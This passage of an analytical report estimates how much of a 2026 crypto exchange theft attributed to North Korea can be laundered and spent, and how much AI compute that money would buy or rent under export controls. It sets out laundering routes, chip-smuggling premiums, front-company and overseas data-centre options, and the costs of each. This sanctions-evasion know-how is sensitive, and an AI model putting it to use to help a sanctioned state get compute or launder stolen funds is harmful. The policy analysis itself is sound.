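| Lost through trading at bad prices | $119 million |
| Held as SOL, another such coin | Somewhat under $100 million |
| Ripple's dollar token, sold before Ripple froze the rest | $48 million |
| Unexplained | About $400 million |

The SOL value is estimated from later prices, and some of the trading losses may overlap with other rows. The unexplained $400 million is probably many smaller holdings on the ten blockchains. The thieves may no longer have all of it, because the frozen total has risen since that night.

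It is hard to say how much freezes have reduced the amount that can be spent. EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) reported that Binance counted about $3 billion as frozen on 30 October, while Reuters gave $2.85 billion four weeks later. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) uses a broader measure, saying the government has helped with "the freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of over $2.9 billion. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) estimated that wallets linked to the attack held $2.35 billion on 22 November. That is close to TRM Labs' figure from three weeks earlier, even though prices had fallen by about a fifth, so either the estimate uses October prices or the thieves had swapped other assets into these wallets.

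The sums named in the court cases are part of the money already frozen, so adding them to the frozen total would count them twice. On 12 November the Justice Department said it had court authorisation to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, which was part of the $2.7 billion already frozen, according to ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). On 23 November the department asked a court to transfer ownership of about $1.17 billion to the government through forfeiture. These assets were also already under restraint, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026). They are USDC coins that Circle had frozen, and the court had not ruled as of 24 November, according to Stone's *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (2026). Circle has agreed to issue replacement tokens if the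 government wins.

North Korea lost the use of the coins when Circle froze them, so forfeiture only determines who gets the money. Binance may have to wait, and other people may make claims. After the KelpDAO theft in April, families with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea tried to claim the frozen part of the stolen funds, crypto.news reported.

White notes that some freezes are weaker than others. Tether and Circle can destroy a frozen token and issue a new one to the victim. A decentralised service can often only refuse to process transactions from certain addresses, so the coins stay in a wallet that only the thief can open. White puts about $600 million, out of roughly $3 billion, in this weaker group. The thief could move these coins again if the service's operators later lifted the block, though that seems unlikely.

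### An estimate of spendable proceeds

No investigator has publicly documented a cash payout from the Binance theft. The estimates below therefore cover the coins that the thieves hold or are laundering, and how much cash those coins might eventually bring in.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin and ether | $1.7 billion | $1.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Other coins the thieves can still use | None | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
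| Share later frozen, seized or never sold | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Cost of swaps and brokers | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Spendable proceeds | $0.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Share of the $6.36 billion taken | 11% | 25% | 44% |

All three estimates count the same bitcoin and ether and assume that the existing freezes hold. The low estimate uses CoinLab's later prices, the middle one uses prices from about 20 November, and the high one assumes that prices recover to their 30 October level.

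For the other coins, the high estimate starts with the $1.26 billion and subtracts $119 million for bad trades and $200 million for later freezes, which leaves a little over $0.9 billion. The middle estimate assumes the thieves can use only about a third of that, partly because JustLend could block them and XRP and SOL have fallen in price.

The weakest assumption is the share of the money that investigators will catch along the way. The high estimate assumes 5%, close to the 3% frozen in the Bybit case. The low estimate assumes 40%, on the view that brokers cannot handle so much notorious money, so a large part of it sits in wallets indefinitely or gets stuck at exchanges. The brokers' discount is also uncertain, because they do not advertise it. The middle estimate puts it at 15%, slightly more than the hackers gave up in their hurry to get out of USDT, because a broker who risks prison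 would presumably want at least as much.

North Korea may also have received its share already. Michael Barnhart, the researcher who told The Record that TraderTraitor hands funds to Chinese launderers almost at once, did not say on what terms. If the launderers work for a commission, North Korea still owns the coins and bears the losses from the fall in prices. But if they buy the coins outright, North Korea may already have been paid in yuan or goods, and the launderers bear the later losses. The public ledger shows where the coins go, but not which arrangement applies.

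Ari Redbord, TRM Labs' head of policy, told Reuters that the laundering could take months or even years. If the middle estimate of $1.6 billion arrived evenly over two years, it would be about $67 million a month. North Korea could not count on such a steady flow, but it would be wrong to assume that it would have the full amount next spring.

These figures leave out what remains from earlier thefts. North Korea may still have some of the Bybit money. The FBI has also blamed it for FaceStealer, a scheme that took $400 million over 18 months by hijacking messaging accounts and using deepfake videos. Money from many smaller victims may be easier to spend because it attracts less attention than coins from the Bybit theft, the largest in history.

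### Is cashing out the weakest link?

Governments have good reason to concentrate on the cash-out. A hack takes place inside a private company, and most countries have neither the skills nor the money to trace coins across blockchains. But 38 North argues that a broker, bank account or exchange office is in some country's territory, where the police can act against it. North Korea needs brokers and cannot easily train its own the way it trains hackers. Brokers also depend on trust, so arresting one can scare off others who were not involved.

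Exchanges have also become harder to use. 38 North describes a payment company in Singapore that was converting bitcoin to USDT for a corporate customer when it received an alert linking one of the customer's wallets to the Lazarus Group. The company suspended the accounts and froze the funds. Governments have given companies strong reasons to do this. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists counted at least $5.8 billion in fines, penalties and settlements against cryptocurrency exchanges worldwide.

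Sanctions put pressure on the people and companies that handle stolen coins. In December 2024 the United States sanctioned two Chinese nationals and a company in the United Arab Emirates, accusing them of converting stolen cryptocurrency for Sim's network. In October 2025 FinCEN cut Huione off from the American banking system. A bank elsewhere in Asia that wants to keep its own dollar accounts will be reluctant to deal with Huione, even if local law allows it.

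But the launderers have adapted every time. In 2017, according to 38 North, they avoided the big exchanges by trading directly with individuals who held large sums. By 2022 they were depositing coins at exchanges in Eastern Europe and Asia that mostly ignored police requests. By 2025 they had moved to the underground brokers. US indictments also do little to stop traders whom China will not arrest. Two of the traders in Sim's network were reportedly still converting stolen coins in October 2023, six months after the United States charged Sim with conspiring with them.

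Swap services are a different problem because there may be no company to punish. The FBI named THORChain's operators when it asked for help blocking the Binance money, a step that Redbord called "pretty extraordinary", but the launderers kept using THORChain. Chad Barraford, one of its founders, argued that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but North Korea's past behaviour supports the point. The US Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in 2022, but an appeals court ruled two years later that it had no power to sanction software that nobody owns, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025.

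A fast response also doesn't always slow the thieves down. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reported that the KelpDAO hackers moved about $175 million into new wallets within days and began sending it through THORChain and other services, while parts of the industry rushed to block them. By June, most of the money that had not been frozen had gone through privacy tools.

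On balance, governments can do the most damage when thieves try to cash out, but so far they have made this slower and more expensive without stopping it. Freezing stablecoins was the only measure that clearly had a large effect on the Binance haul, keeping more than $2.5 billion from the thieves in a single night. It worked because the wallets happened to hold so much in stablecoins. Hackers who expect a freeze within 40 minutes will try to take bitcoin and ether first, or have buyers ready for the stablecoins.

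### Paying without cashing out

North Korea can sometimes avoid brokers by paying in cryptocurrency. MSMT found that North Korea had used stablecoins directly in deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper. 38 North lists several cases. In 2024 North Korean officials had a contract to sell portable air-defence missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in USDT, and a North Korean company tried to buy Russian fuel with USDT. A procurement agent tried to sell several tonnes of gold for about $300 million in USDT. In 2025 the same agent planned to spend almost $1 million in USDT on an armoured vehicle.

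Most of these are attempts or sales, and the buyers and sellers were already in the business of breaking sanctions. Anyone who accepts USDT from North Korea also risks having Tether freeze it, and will want a better price or payment from a wallet with no obvious links to crime. Bitcoin avoids the risk of a freeze, but its price is volatile and fell by nearly a fifth in three weeks in November.

An ordinary seller of AI servers would require more of a buyer than an arms dealer would. It expects a bank transfer, usually in dollars, from an account in the name of the company on the order. The buyer's and seller's banks both screen the payment, and either can ask where the money came from. A large order normally requires a contract, a delivery address and some evidence that the buyer has a use for the equipment. A data centre operator that rents out servers has much the same requirements and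 expects monthly payment.

A broker may hand over yuan in dozens of personal accounts, banknotes in Phnom Penh or a shipment of unrelated goods. China limits each person to $50,000 of foreign currency a year, so turning a large sum of yuan into dollars abroad takes another underground banker or a company with false trade invoices. To make a $20 million payment, someone has to gather the money in one business account without alarming the bank. The business also needs a history that makes the purchase believable, because even an established food importer would have trouble explaining an order for AI accelerators.

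Sim's network shows that North Korea can solve this problem on a small scale, since its traders paid for goods in dollars through Hong Kong companies. Prosecutors also accuse Sim of helping with illegal tobacco shipments, a trade with little scrutiny of where the money comes from. Buying chips would take fewer but larger payments to suppliers who are legally required to check their customers. North Korea could instead pay a smuggler in cash or cryptocurrency to deal with the supplier. The smuggler would then need the respectable company and the bank account, and would charge North Korea for both.

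## How much AI compute would the money buy?

At the prices Chinese dealers were asking in early December 2026, $2.4 billion would buy about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Those chips could run more than 100,000 AI agents at once on an open-weight model, but they would provide less than 1% as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The same money would rent about 38,000 B300s for a year, if anyone agreed to supply them.

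Three budgets cover most of the plausible range: $2.4 billion, $1 billion and $100 million. The Binance hackers held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether just after the theft, which is near the top of the estimates of what North Korea can eventually spend. $1 billion is towards the bottom of those estimates. $100 million is about a quarter of what North Korean hackers steal in an ordinary year, excluding the few very large thefts.

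### Prices in late 2026

The B300 is one of Nvidia's most advanced chips and usually comes in servers of eight. One of these servers cost about $550,000 in the United States and about $1 million in China in April 2026, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The Chinese price had nearly doubled since late 2025 because an American crackdown on smuggling cut supply while demand kept growing.

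The price then rose much faster. By 10 October, dealers in Shenzhen were asking more than 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million), according to *倒卖B300* (财经杂志, 2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing. In late November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese report, gave a price of $3 million and quoted resellers who had run out of B300s and could offer only older chips.

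These are asking prices in a market with little stock, and they may be a poor guide to what a large order would cost. A buyer who paid $3 million for a server and rented it out at American rates would need almost six years to earn back the price, even without counting electricity, so few people are probably buying at that price as an investment. One dealer whom Caijing followed spent two months in Shenzhen without completing a sale, though another saw at least four B300 servers in three Hong Kong warehouses.

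Ordering ahead is cheaper, but the seller may back out if prices rise, and a sanctioned state could hardly take the seller to court. In early September one seller offered B300 servers for delivery within four to eight weeks at 10.3 million yuan each, while servers available immediately cost more than 15 million. If a seller agrees to deliver at 7 million yuan and the price then rises to 13 million, the seller can pay the buyer a 30% penalty and still make almost 4 million yuan more by selling to someone else.

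Rental prices vary less, though the figures differ by source. Liquid Compute, a startup that tracks more than 200 data centre companies, put the B300 at $7.19 per GPU-hour (one chip for one hour) on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). That was down from $7.72 a month earlier but up from $4.55 a year earlier. The cloud company Nebius has charged $9.50 since October, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $10.85 on 28 November.

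### What each budget would buy

The number of chips depends on the budget, the ordinary cost of installing each chip, and how much more a smuggler charges:

*number of accelerators = budget ÷ (installed cost per accelerator × smuggling premium)*

Each chip's share of a $550,000 server is about $69,000. The servers also need switches and cables to connect them. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* divides about $716 billion of capital spending into $430 billion for computing hardware, $72 billion for networking and $214 billion for buildings and power. On that split, networking adds about 17% to the hardware cost, bringing the installed cost to roughly $80,000 per chip. IntuitionLabs lists a cost of $5.7 million to deploy a larger Nvidia system, a rack of 72 chips, which is about $79,000 per chip. Another estimate on its list is only $3 million to $4 million, or about $42,000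 to $56,000 per chip.

A reasonable starting assumption is that smuggled equipment costs 5 times the American price. A smuggled server at $3 million costs about 5.5 times the American price, but network equipment is easier to find and should carry a smaller markup. Under this assumption, each installed chip costs $400,000, so $1 billion buys 2,500 chips.

We assume each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. Epoch AI's cost model for a large AI data centre adds 14% to the equipment's power for cooling and electrical losses.

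The amount of training the chips could do follows from a second formula:

*training compute = accelerators × operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds*

Nvidia's B300 has a top speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, slightly more than twice that of an H100. Nvidia's headline figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁶ is for 4-bit numbers, which suit running a model better than training one. This estimate assumes 40% utilisation, meaning that chips sustain 40% of their top speed in practice. For $1 billion and a 90-day run, the total is 2,500 chips × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

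| Buying at five times the US price | $100 million | $1 billion | $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 chips | 250 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Eight-chip servers | 31 | 312 | 750 |
| Power for the equipment | 0.5 MW | 5 MW | 12 MW |
| Power with cooling and losses | 0.6 MW | 5.7 MW | 13.7 MW |
| Operations in 90 days | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |

The table assumes that the buyer already has a suitable building. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*, everything except the computing hardware typically costs $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $14 million per megawatt. Including this would add $28,000 per chip and reduce the table's totals by about 7%. For a company buying chips at ordinary prices, the same building would make up about a quarter of the total cost.

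### What the same money would rent

Renting needs only the price per hour:

*accelerator-hours = budget ÷ price per GPU-hour*

At $7.19 an hour, $100 million buys 13.9 million hours. The total number of operations is the same whether the customer uses those hours in a short burst or spreads them over years.

| Renting at $7.19 per GPU-hour | $100 million | $1 billion | $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
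| B300 chips for a year | 1,600 | 16,000 | 38,000 |
| B300 chips for 90 days | 6,400 | 64,000 | 155,000 |
| Total operations in training | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

In a 90-day run, rented chips would do about 26 times as much training as smuggled chips bought for the same money. The buyer could keep using the smuggled chips afterwards, but even with free electricity, they would have to run continuously for more than six years before buying became cheaper than renting. At the ordinary American price, it would take about 15 months. The smuggling premium therefore gives a barred buyer a strong financial reason to rent.

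The largest of these rentals are unrealistic. A cluster of 155,000 B300s would use about 310 megawatts, and hardly any provider has that much to spare. Even ordinary customers struggled to find clusters in spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Asian data centres have had more spare capacity since November, when the United States restricted the service they could offer Chinese companies. An order for a few thousand chips would be believable, but anyone asking for tens of thousands would be among the industry's biggest customers.

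A provider that asked its customers few questions would presumably charge more. At twice Liquid Compute's price, $1 billion would still buy 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, 13 times what the purchased cluster could do in 90 days.

### How the result changes with worse supplies

The purchase estimate depends most on the smuggling premium, which rose from roughly 1 to more than 5 in a year. The table shows several alternatives for the $100 million budget. The results for $1 billion and $2.4 billion are 10 and 24 times as large, if the market can supply that many chips.

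| Case, for $100 million | Chips | Power for equipment | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300s at five times the US price | 250 | 0.5 MW | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Premium doubles to ten | 125 | 0.25 MW | 0.9 × 10²⁴ |
| No premium | 1,250 | 2.5 MW | 8.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Only A100s, at June 2026 prices | 7,600 | 7 MW | 7.4 × 10²⁴ |
| B300s without fast networking | 250 | 0.5 MW | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
| B300s, with a tenth kept for parts | 225 | 0.45 MW | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

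Older chips are better value than the newest ones. The A100, from 2020, trains models at about a seventh of the B300's speed. But Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reported in June that A100 servers cost up to 600,000 yuan in China, or around $11,000 per chip if each server holds the usual eight. At that price, $100 million of A100s could do four times as much training as $100 million of B300s. The price has probably risen since, because buyers who can't find B300s are turning to A100s, but even if it had doubled, A100s would still provide twice as much training per dollar.

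A100s need about three times as much electricity as B300s for the same work. They also have less memory, so a trillion-weight model that fits in one B300 server would need two eight-chip A100 servers. A thousand servers are much harder to collect and hide than thirty.

The age of the chip makes little difference to what renters pay for a training run. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that customers were paying $2.74 per GPU-hour for H100s in October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The H100 is slightly less than half as fast as the B300 and rents for 38% to 49% of the price, so the cost per operation is almost the same.

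Without networking equipment, a cluster is a collection of separate servers. Each could still run a model that fits in its own memory, so people using the models might not notice. Training across many servers would slow down badly, and the table is based on an assumed fall in utilisation from 40% to 10%. Some training methods exchange results much less often and could recover some of the loss, but they are harder to use than the standard ones.

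Spare parts matter less at first. Nvidia has said it gives no service or support to systems that reach China unlawfully, but GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China that salvage components from dead chips and modify boards by hand. An owner could also keep a tenth of the servers for parts, giving up a tenth of the compute. Over several years, however, the chips' lifespan matters a great deal. In Epoch AI's cost model, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $7 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion if it lasts three.

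A buyer facing the doubled premium, the poor network and the parts shortage together would have about a ninth of the original training compute.

### Compared with the largest AI developers

The 6,000 chips in the $2.4 billion purchase would take almost three years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4. By then, the resulting model would be four years behind, and part of the cluster would have broken down. The 2,500 chips in a $1 billion purchase would take seven years.

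In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre, at 946 megawatts, nearly 80 times the 12 megawatts of the $2.4 billion purchase. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five data centres of at least one gigawatt, each run by a different company, to start up during the year.

The smuggling premium explains only part of this gap. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, a site the size of Colossus 2 would cost a company paying normal prices about $42 billion, so $2.4 billion would buy one-seventeenth of it. If the hardware cost five times the normal price, the site would cost around $155 billion, more than five times North Korea's annual economic output. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates that data centers using Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips will cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt,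 according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

The leading companies also spend on this scale every year. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $2.4 billion every two and a half weeks. The capital spending that Creative Strategies analysed is about 300 times the biggest of the three budgets.

Renting comes closer, because about $1.1 billion would in theory pay for as many operations as Grok 4's training run. But Grok 4 is a 2025 model, and developers also use large amounts of compute on experiments and failed runs before the final one. A state trying this for the first time would probably waste more than an experienced company.

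### Running a model that already exists

Running a strong open-weight model takes far less compute than training one. Many large open-weight models use only a fraction of their weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A model that uses 32 billion of its trillion weights per token needs about two operations for each weight used, or 64 billion per token. A B300 server running at 10% of its 16-bit speed could in principle produce 28,000 of these tokens per second.

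A cautious estimate is 10,000 tokens per second per server, which allows for long inputs and imperfect software. An AI agent working continuously might write 50 tokens per second, so one server could support 200 agents. At that rate, $100 million would buy enough servers for about 6,000 agents, $1 billion enough for 60,000, and $2.4 billion enough for 150,000. One server could handle more people chatting with a model, because they leave it idle most of the time. If each person kept it busy 2% of the time, a server could handle 10,000 people.

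Sums much smaller than the proceeds of a major exchange theft are enough for useful work. Renting one eight-chip server for a year costs about $500,000. Each of the two sanctioned Russians allegedly handled roughly $3.5 million for North Korea's IT worker scheme. That amount would rent seven servers for a year, enough to run about 1,400 agents.

It is harder to estimate what a sanctioned state could do with thousands of AI agents. They might write fake job applications, search software for flaws or help the state's IT workers hold several jobs at once. For any of these uses, the quality of the model and the skill of the people directing the agents would matter at least as much as the number of chips.

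### What each budget means for the three aims

The clearest benchmark for training a capable model from scratch is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights active for each token. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the run took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Budget spent on smuggled B300s | Running existing models | Training specialised models | Competing at the frontier |
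|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | About 6,000 agents at once | Adapting many open-weight models, or training one the size of DeepSeek-V3 in under six months | Out of reach |
| $1 billion | About 60,000 agents | A run the size of DeepSeek-V3 in 17 days | Out of reach; Grok 4's training would take seven years |
| $2.4 billion | About 150,000 agents | A run the size of DeepSeek-V3 in a week | Out of reach; Grok 4's training would take almost three years |

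Going from $100 million to $1 billion makes the biggest difference for specialised models trained from scratch. With 250 chips, a team gets about two attempts a year, which leaves little room for failure. With 2,500, it can try different approaches, discard the failures and still train several models a year. For adapting existing models, $100 million already buys more compute than most projects could use, and they would run out of good data first.

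The times in the table all assume good networking. Without it, the $100 million buyer would need almost two years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and would do better to adapt an existing model.

### Power, cooling and staff in North Korea

North Korea generates around 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by outside estimates, an average of just under three gigawatts. The $2.4 billion cluster would use about half a percent of that, which the government could supply if it gave the project priority. A copy of Colossus 2 would use more than a third.

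Reliability is a bigger problem than the total amount of electricity. Blackouts and voltage changes are common in North Korea, and a training run that loses power has to restart from its last saved copy. Batteries can cover short gaps and diesel generators longer ones. Running the 13.7-megawatt site entirely on diesel would take about 200,000 barrels a year, two fifths of the 500,000 barrels of refined oil that UN sanctions allow North Korea to import each year. The United States and its allies say the country imports more than the limit, but the army and farms also need the fuel. A site next to a hydroelectric dam, with diesel as a backup, would be better.

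Cooling is manageable at this scale because eight-chip B300 servers come in air-cooled versions and North Korea has long, cold winters. Nvidia's 72-chip racks need liquid cooling, with pumps and pipes that are hard to replace under sanctions, so a buyer in North Korea would have good reason to avoid them.

Training doesn't need a fast internet connection either. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, which a courier could carry on a few hard drives, and a model with a trillion weights takes up only one or two terabytes. An ordinary office connection could carry all the text that the 750 servers write. Agents that browse websites and use online services would need more bandwidth, and their traffic would have to pass through North Korea's few links to the outside world, which foreign intelligence agencies presumably watch closely.

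Money can do least about the shortage of experienced staff, who are needed because large clusters break down often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, a cluster of 6,000 chips would stop about three times a day, and someone would have to find the fault each time without help from Nvidia. North Korea has skilled programmers, but very few people anywhere have run thousands of AI chips together. Its engineers would have to learn on the cluster, so the 40% utilisation in the tables is probably too high for their first year.

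Running models on separate servers is much easier than training them. If a server fails, its users can move to another, and a small team can keep the remaining servers working. North Korea itself could therefore host the $100 million purchase and run models on it with little trouble, but the two larger purchases would be difficult to use well for training.

### Putting the machines abroad

A site abroad could have steady power, commercial cooling and technicians who know the equipment. Chips might also be cheaper there. Buyers pay the fivefold premium in China, where Nvidia can't legally sell B300s. A front company that passed for an ordinary customer elsewhere might pay close to the American price. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 30,000 chips, enough to repeat Grok 4's training in about seven months. Those chips would need about 60 megawatts, and a new building would now be a large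 expense, leaving enough money for about 22,000 chips.

Southeast Asia was the obvious place for this until November 2026. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that sellers now need an American licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. But the rule has left some owners with chips they can't use as planned. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers have offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. That quantity is the right order of magnitude for the $2.4 billion purchase, though a front company would be bidding against legitimate buyers.

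Police in whichever country hosts the machines could seize them. If investigators found a 750-server cluster in Malaysia, North Korea could lose the whole $2.4 billion at once. It could instead spread the servers over a dozen rented rooms in different countries. That would work well for running models, but the connections between the sites would be far too slow for standard training methods.

China and Russia are less likely to seize the equipment on behalf of the United States, and both have the electricity and engineers that North Korea lacks. But neither can buy B300s legally, so the smuggling premium would apply again. North Korea would also depend on a host government that could cut off the power, copy the models or take the chips for its own use.

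Renting chips abroad avoids most of these losses. If a provider closes the account, the customer loses access and perhaps a deposit, but hasn't paid $400,000 for each chip. The customer can also start with a few servers and add more as its engineers learn. For a state with stolen money and little experience, renting a few million dollars of compute would be a more sensible first step than building a secret data centre.

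## What have sanctioned states been seen to buy?

No public report or court case documents a state buying or renting advanced AI accelerators with stolen cryptocurrency. The nearest documented case involves ordinary servers. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) reports that Andariel, a North Korean hacking group, locks organisations' computers for ransom, partly to pay for the online servers it works from. The largest known shipment of accelerators to a sanctioned country was about $300 million of AI servers that reached Russia through India in 2024, and there is no sign that stolen cryptocurrency paid for them.

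### What North Korea's stolen coins have paid for

Governments say that the thefts pay mainly for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. The US government says the same about the wages of North Korea's IT workers, according to The Insider's *U.S. sanctions two Russian nationals for helping North Korea exchange cryptocurrency* (2026).

Most of the public evidence that this money funds weapons is about who controls the hackers and IT workers, not about payments. MSMT found that nearly all the hacking units and IT workers answer to bodies under UN sanctions for their part in weapons programmes, such as the Munitions Industry Department. Some of the money very likely goes to weapons, but nobody has published evidence tracing a particular theft to a particular missile. The same bodies also spend IT workers' earnings on building projects and consumer goods. RAND's *North Korea’s Black Knights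 and Dark Networks* lists fuel, restricted technology and luxury goods among the things that North Korea's sanctions-evasion networks buy.

Investigators found that a representative of Saeng Pil Trading Company, which sells weapons for North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, controlled accounts in Cambodia that held part of the money from the 2022 Ronin cryptocurrency theft. MSMT did not say what, if anything, the representative bought with it.

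In the Andariel case, hackers turned extorted cryptocurrency into computing power. In July 2024 US prosecutors charged Rim Jong Hyok, an alleged member of the group, over attacks on American hospitals and medical companies. They say the group laundered the ransoms through China and used the proceeds to buy servers, from which it then attacked defence companies and government agencies. The companies that supplied the servers presumably did not know who the customer was. However, servers of this kind are cheap and have no AI accelerators.

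MSMT also describes five deals in USDT. North Korea would have been the buyer in only two of them, and there is no evidence that it completed either.

| Case | What happened | Link to stolen coins |
|---|---|---|
| Servers for Andariel | Bought | Strong: prosecutors traced ransom money to the purchase |
| Goods bought through Sim Hyon Sop's traders | Paid for in dollars through Hong Kong companies | Strong for the money, but little is public about the goods |
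| Saeng Pil's accounts in Cambodia | Held money from the Ronin theft | Strong for the money, but no known purchase |
| Armoured vehicle, nearly $1 million | Planned purchase in USDT | None published |
| Russian fuel | Attempted purchase in USDT | None published |
| Portable missiles for a buyer in Sudan, over $10 million | Contract to sell for USDT | None: North Korea was the seller |
| Radios and ground radar for a buyer in Laos | Sold, partly for USDT | None: North Korea was the seller |
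| Several tonnes of gold, about $300 million | Attempted sale for USDT | None: North Korea was the seller |

The sales make it harder to link later purchases to stolen funds, because a North Korean payment in USDT may come from selling radar rather than from theft. North Korea's First Credit Bank also keeps reserves in dozens of cryptocurrency wallets, where the proceeds of thefts and sales could easily mix.

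Usually the trail ends even earlier, when a broker takes the coins and pays out yuan. MSMT reported that by September 2025 North Korea had converted into ordinary money all of the roughly $1.46 billion stolen from Bybit that February, though elsewhere in the report it calls this only likely. One broker in Hong Kong handled more than $100 million of it, and one in Russia cashed out at least $60 million, some of which came from other thefts. That leaves about $1.3 billion with no published route, and there is no public list of what any of the money bought. The middle estimate of what North Korea will be able to spend from the Binance theft is $1.6 billion, so it has probably already spent or saved a similar amount without outsiders learning where it went.

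### The AI hardware seen in North Korea

North Korea has worked on AI since at least 1998, when it developed Eunbyul, a program that plays the board game Go. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a survey by Hyuk Kim, covers more recent work, including wargame simulations and nuclear reactor safety. Kim also found that some North Korean researchers had worked with scholars abroad, including in China.

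*김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025), a Korean-language study of North Korea's cyber and AI strategy, concludes that the government is deliberately developing both fields despite its isolation. The obstacles it identifies are limited hardware, energy problems, and a shortage of data caused by networks that are closed to the outside. A defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* also named high-performance hardware as a challenge, along with internet access and contact with foreign researchers.

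The best-known evidence about the hardware comes from a November 2025 study by South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS). The institute examined North Korean papers on recognising faces, tracking multiple objects in video, imitating voices and identifying accents. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), the North Korean researchers concentrate on lightweight algorithms that need little power and data.

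Press accounts made the study sound more dramatic. Patrick reported in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* that some of the research used an Nvidia "GeForce RTX 2700". Nvidia has never sold a card with that name, and the number is probably a slip for the RTX 2070, part of its 2018 range. The article also mentions a "Pyongyang Lee University", which looks like a mistranslation of the Korean name for a university of science.

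The word "banned" is also misleading. US export controls cover almost everything sent to North Korea, so the ban doesn't mean that the card is powerful. The RTX 2070 is a gaming card that went on sale for $499. The institute warned about what might happen if North Korea combined this research with high-performance computing. It did not find that hackers had used the cards to steal cryptocurrency.

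The specifications show how far a gaming card of that age is from a current data-centre accelerator.

| | GeForce RTX 2070 | B300 | B300 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 8 GB | 288 GB | 36 times |
| Speed of reading memory | 448 GB per second | 8,000 GB per second | 18 times |
| Top speed at 16-bit precision | 6 × 10¹³ operations per second | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | 38 times |
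| Dedicated link to other chips | None | 1,800 GB per second | Not comparable |

The gap in training speed is probably more than 38-fold, because the RTX 2070 runs at half its top speed in the more accurate mode that developers often use for training. The lack of a fast link between cards matters even more, because it would take 125 of them just to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, and they would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. At 40% of its top speed, a single card would need more than 4,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

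The card is adequate, though, for the work in the North Korean papers. A face-recognition model may have only tens of millions of weights, which fit easily in eight gigabytes of memory. A state can do useful surveillance or make convincing fake voices with a consumer gaming card. Newer gaming cards can do more, and Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes.

North Korea has also bought more than 2,000 PCs and graphics cards from a Chinese trader, according to 38 North. 38 North interprets them as classroom machines for teaching people to code and hack, but acknowledges that the purchase alone does not establish their purpose. If all 2,000 PCs had a card as fast as the RTX 2070, which is a generous assumption, their combined top speed would match about 50 B300s, or six or seven servers. The PCs could not work together like a real cluster, but they could run many small models separately.

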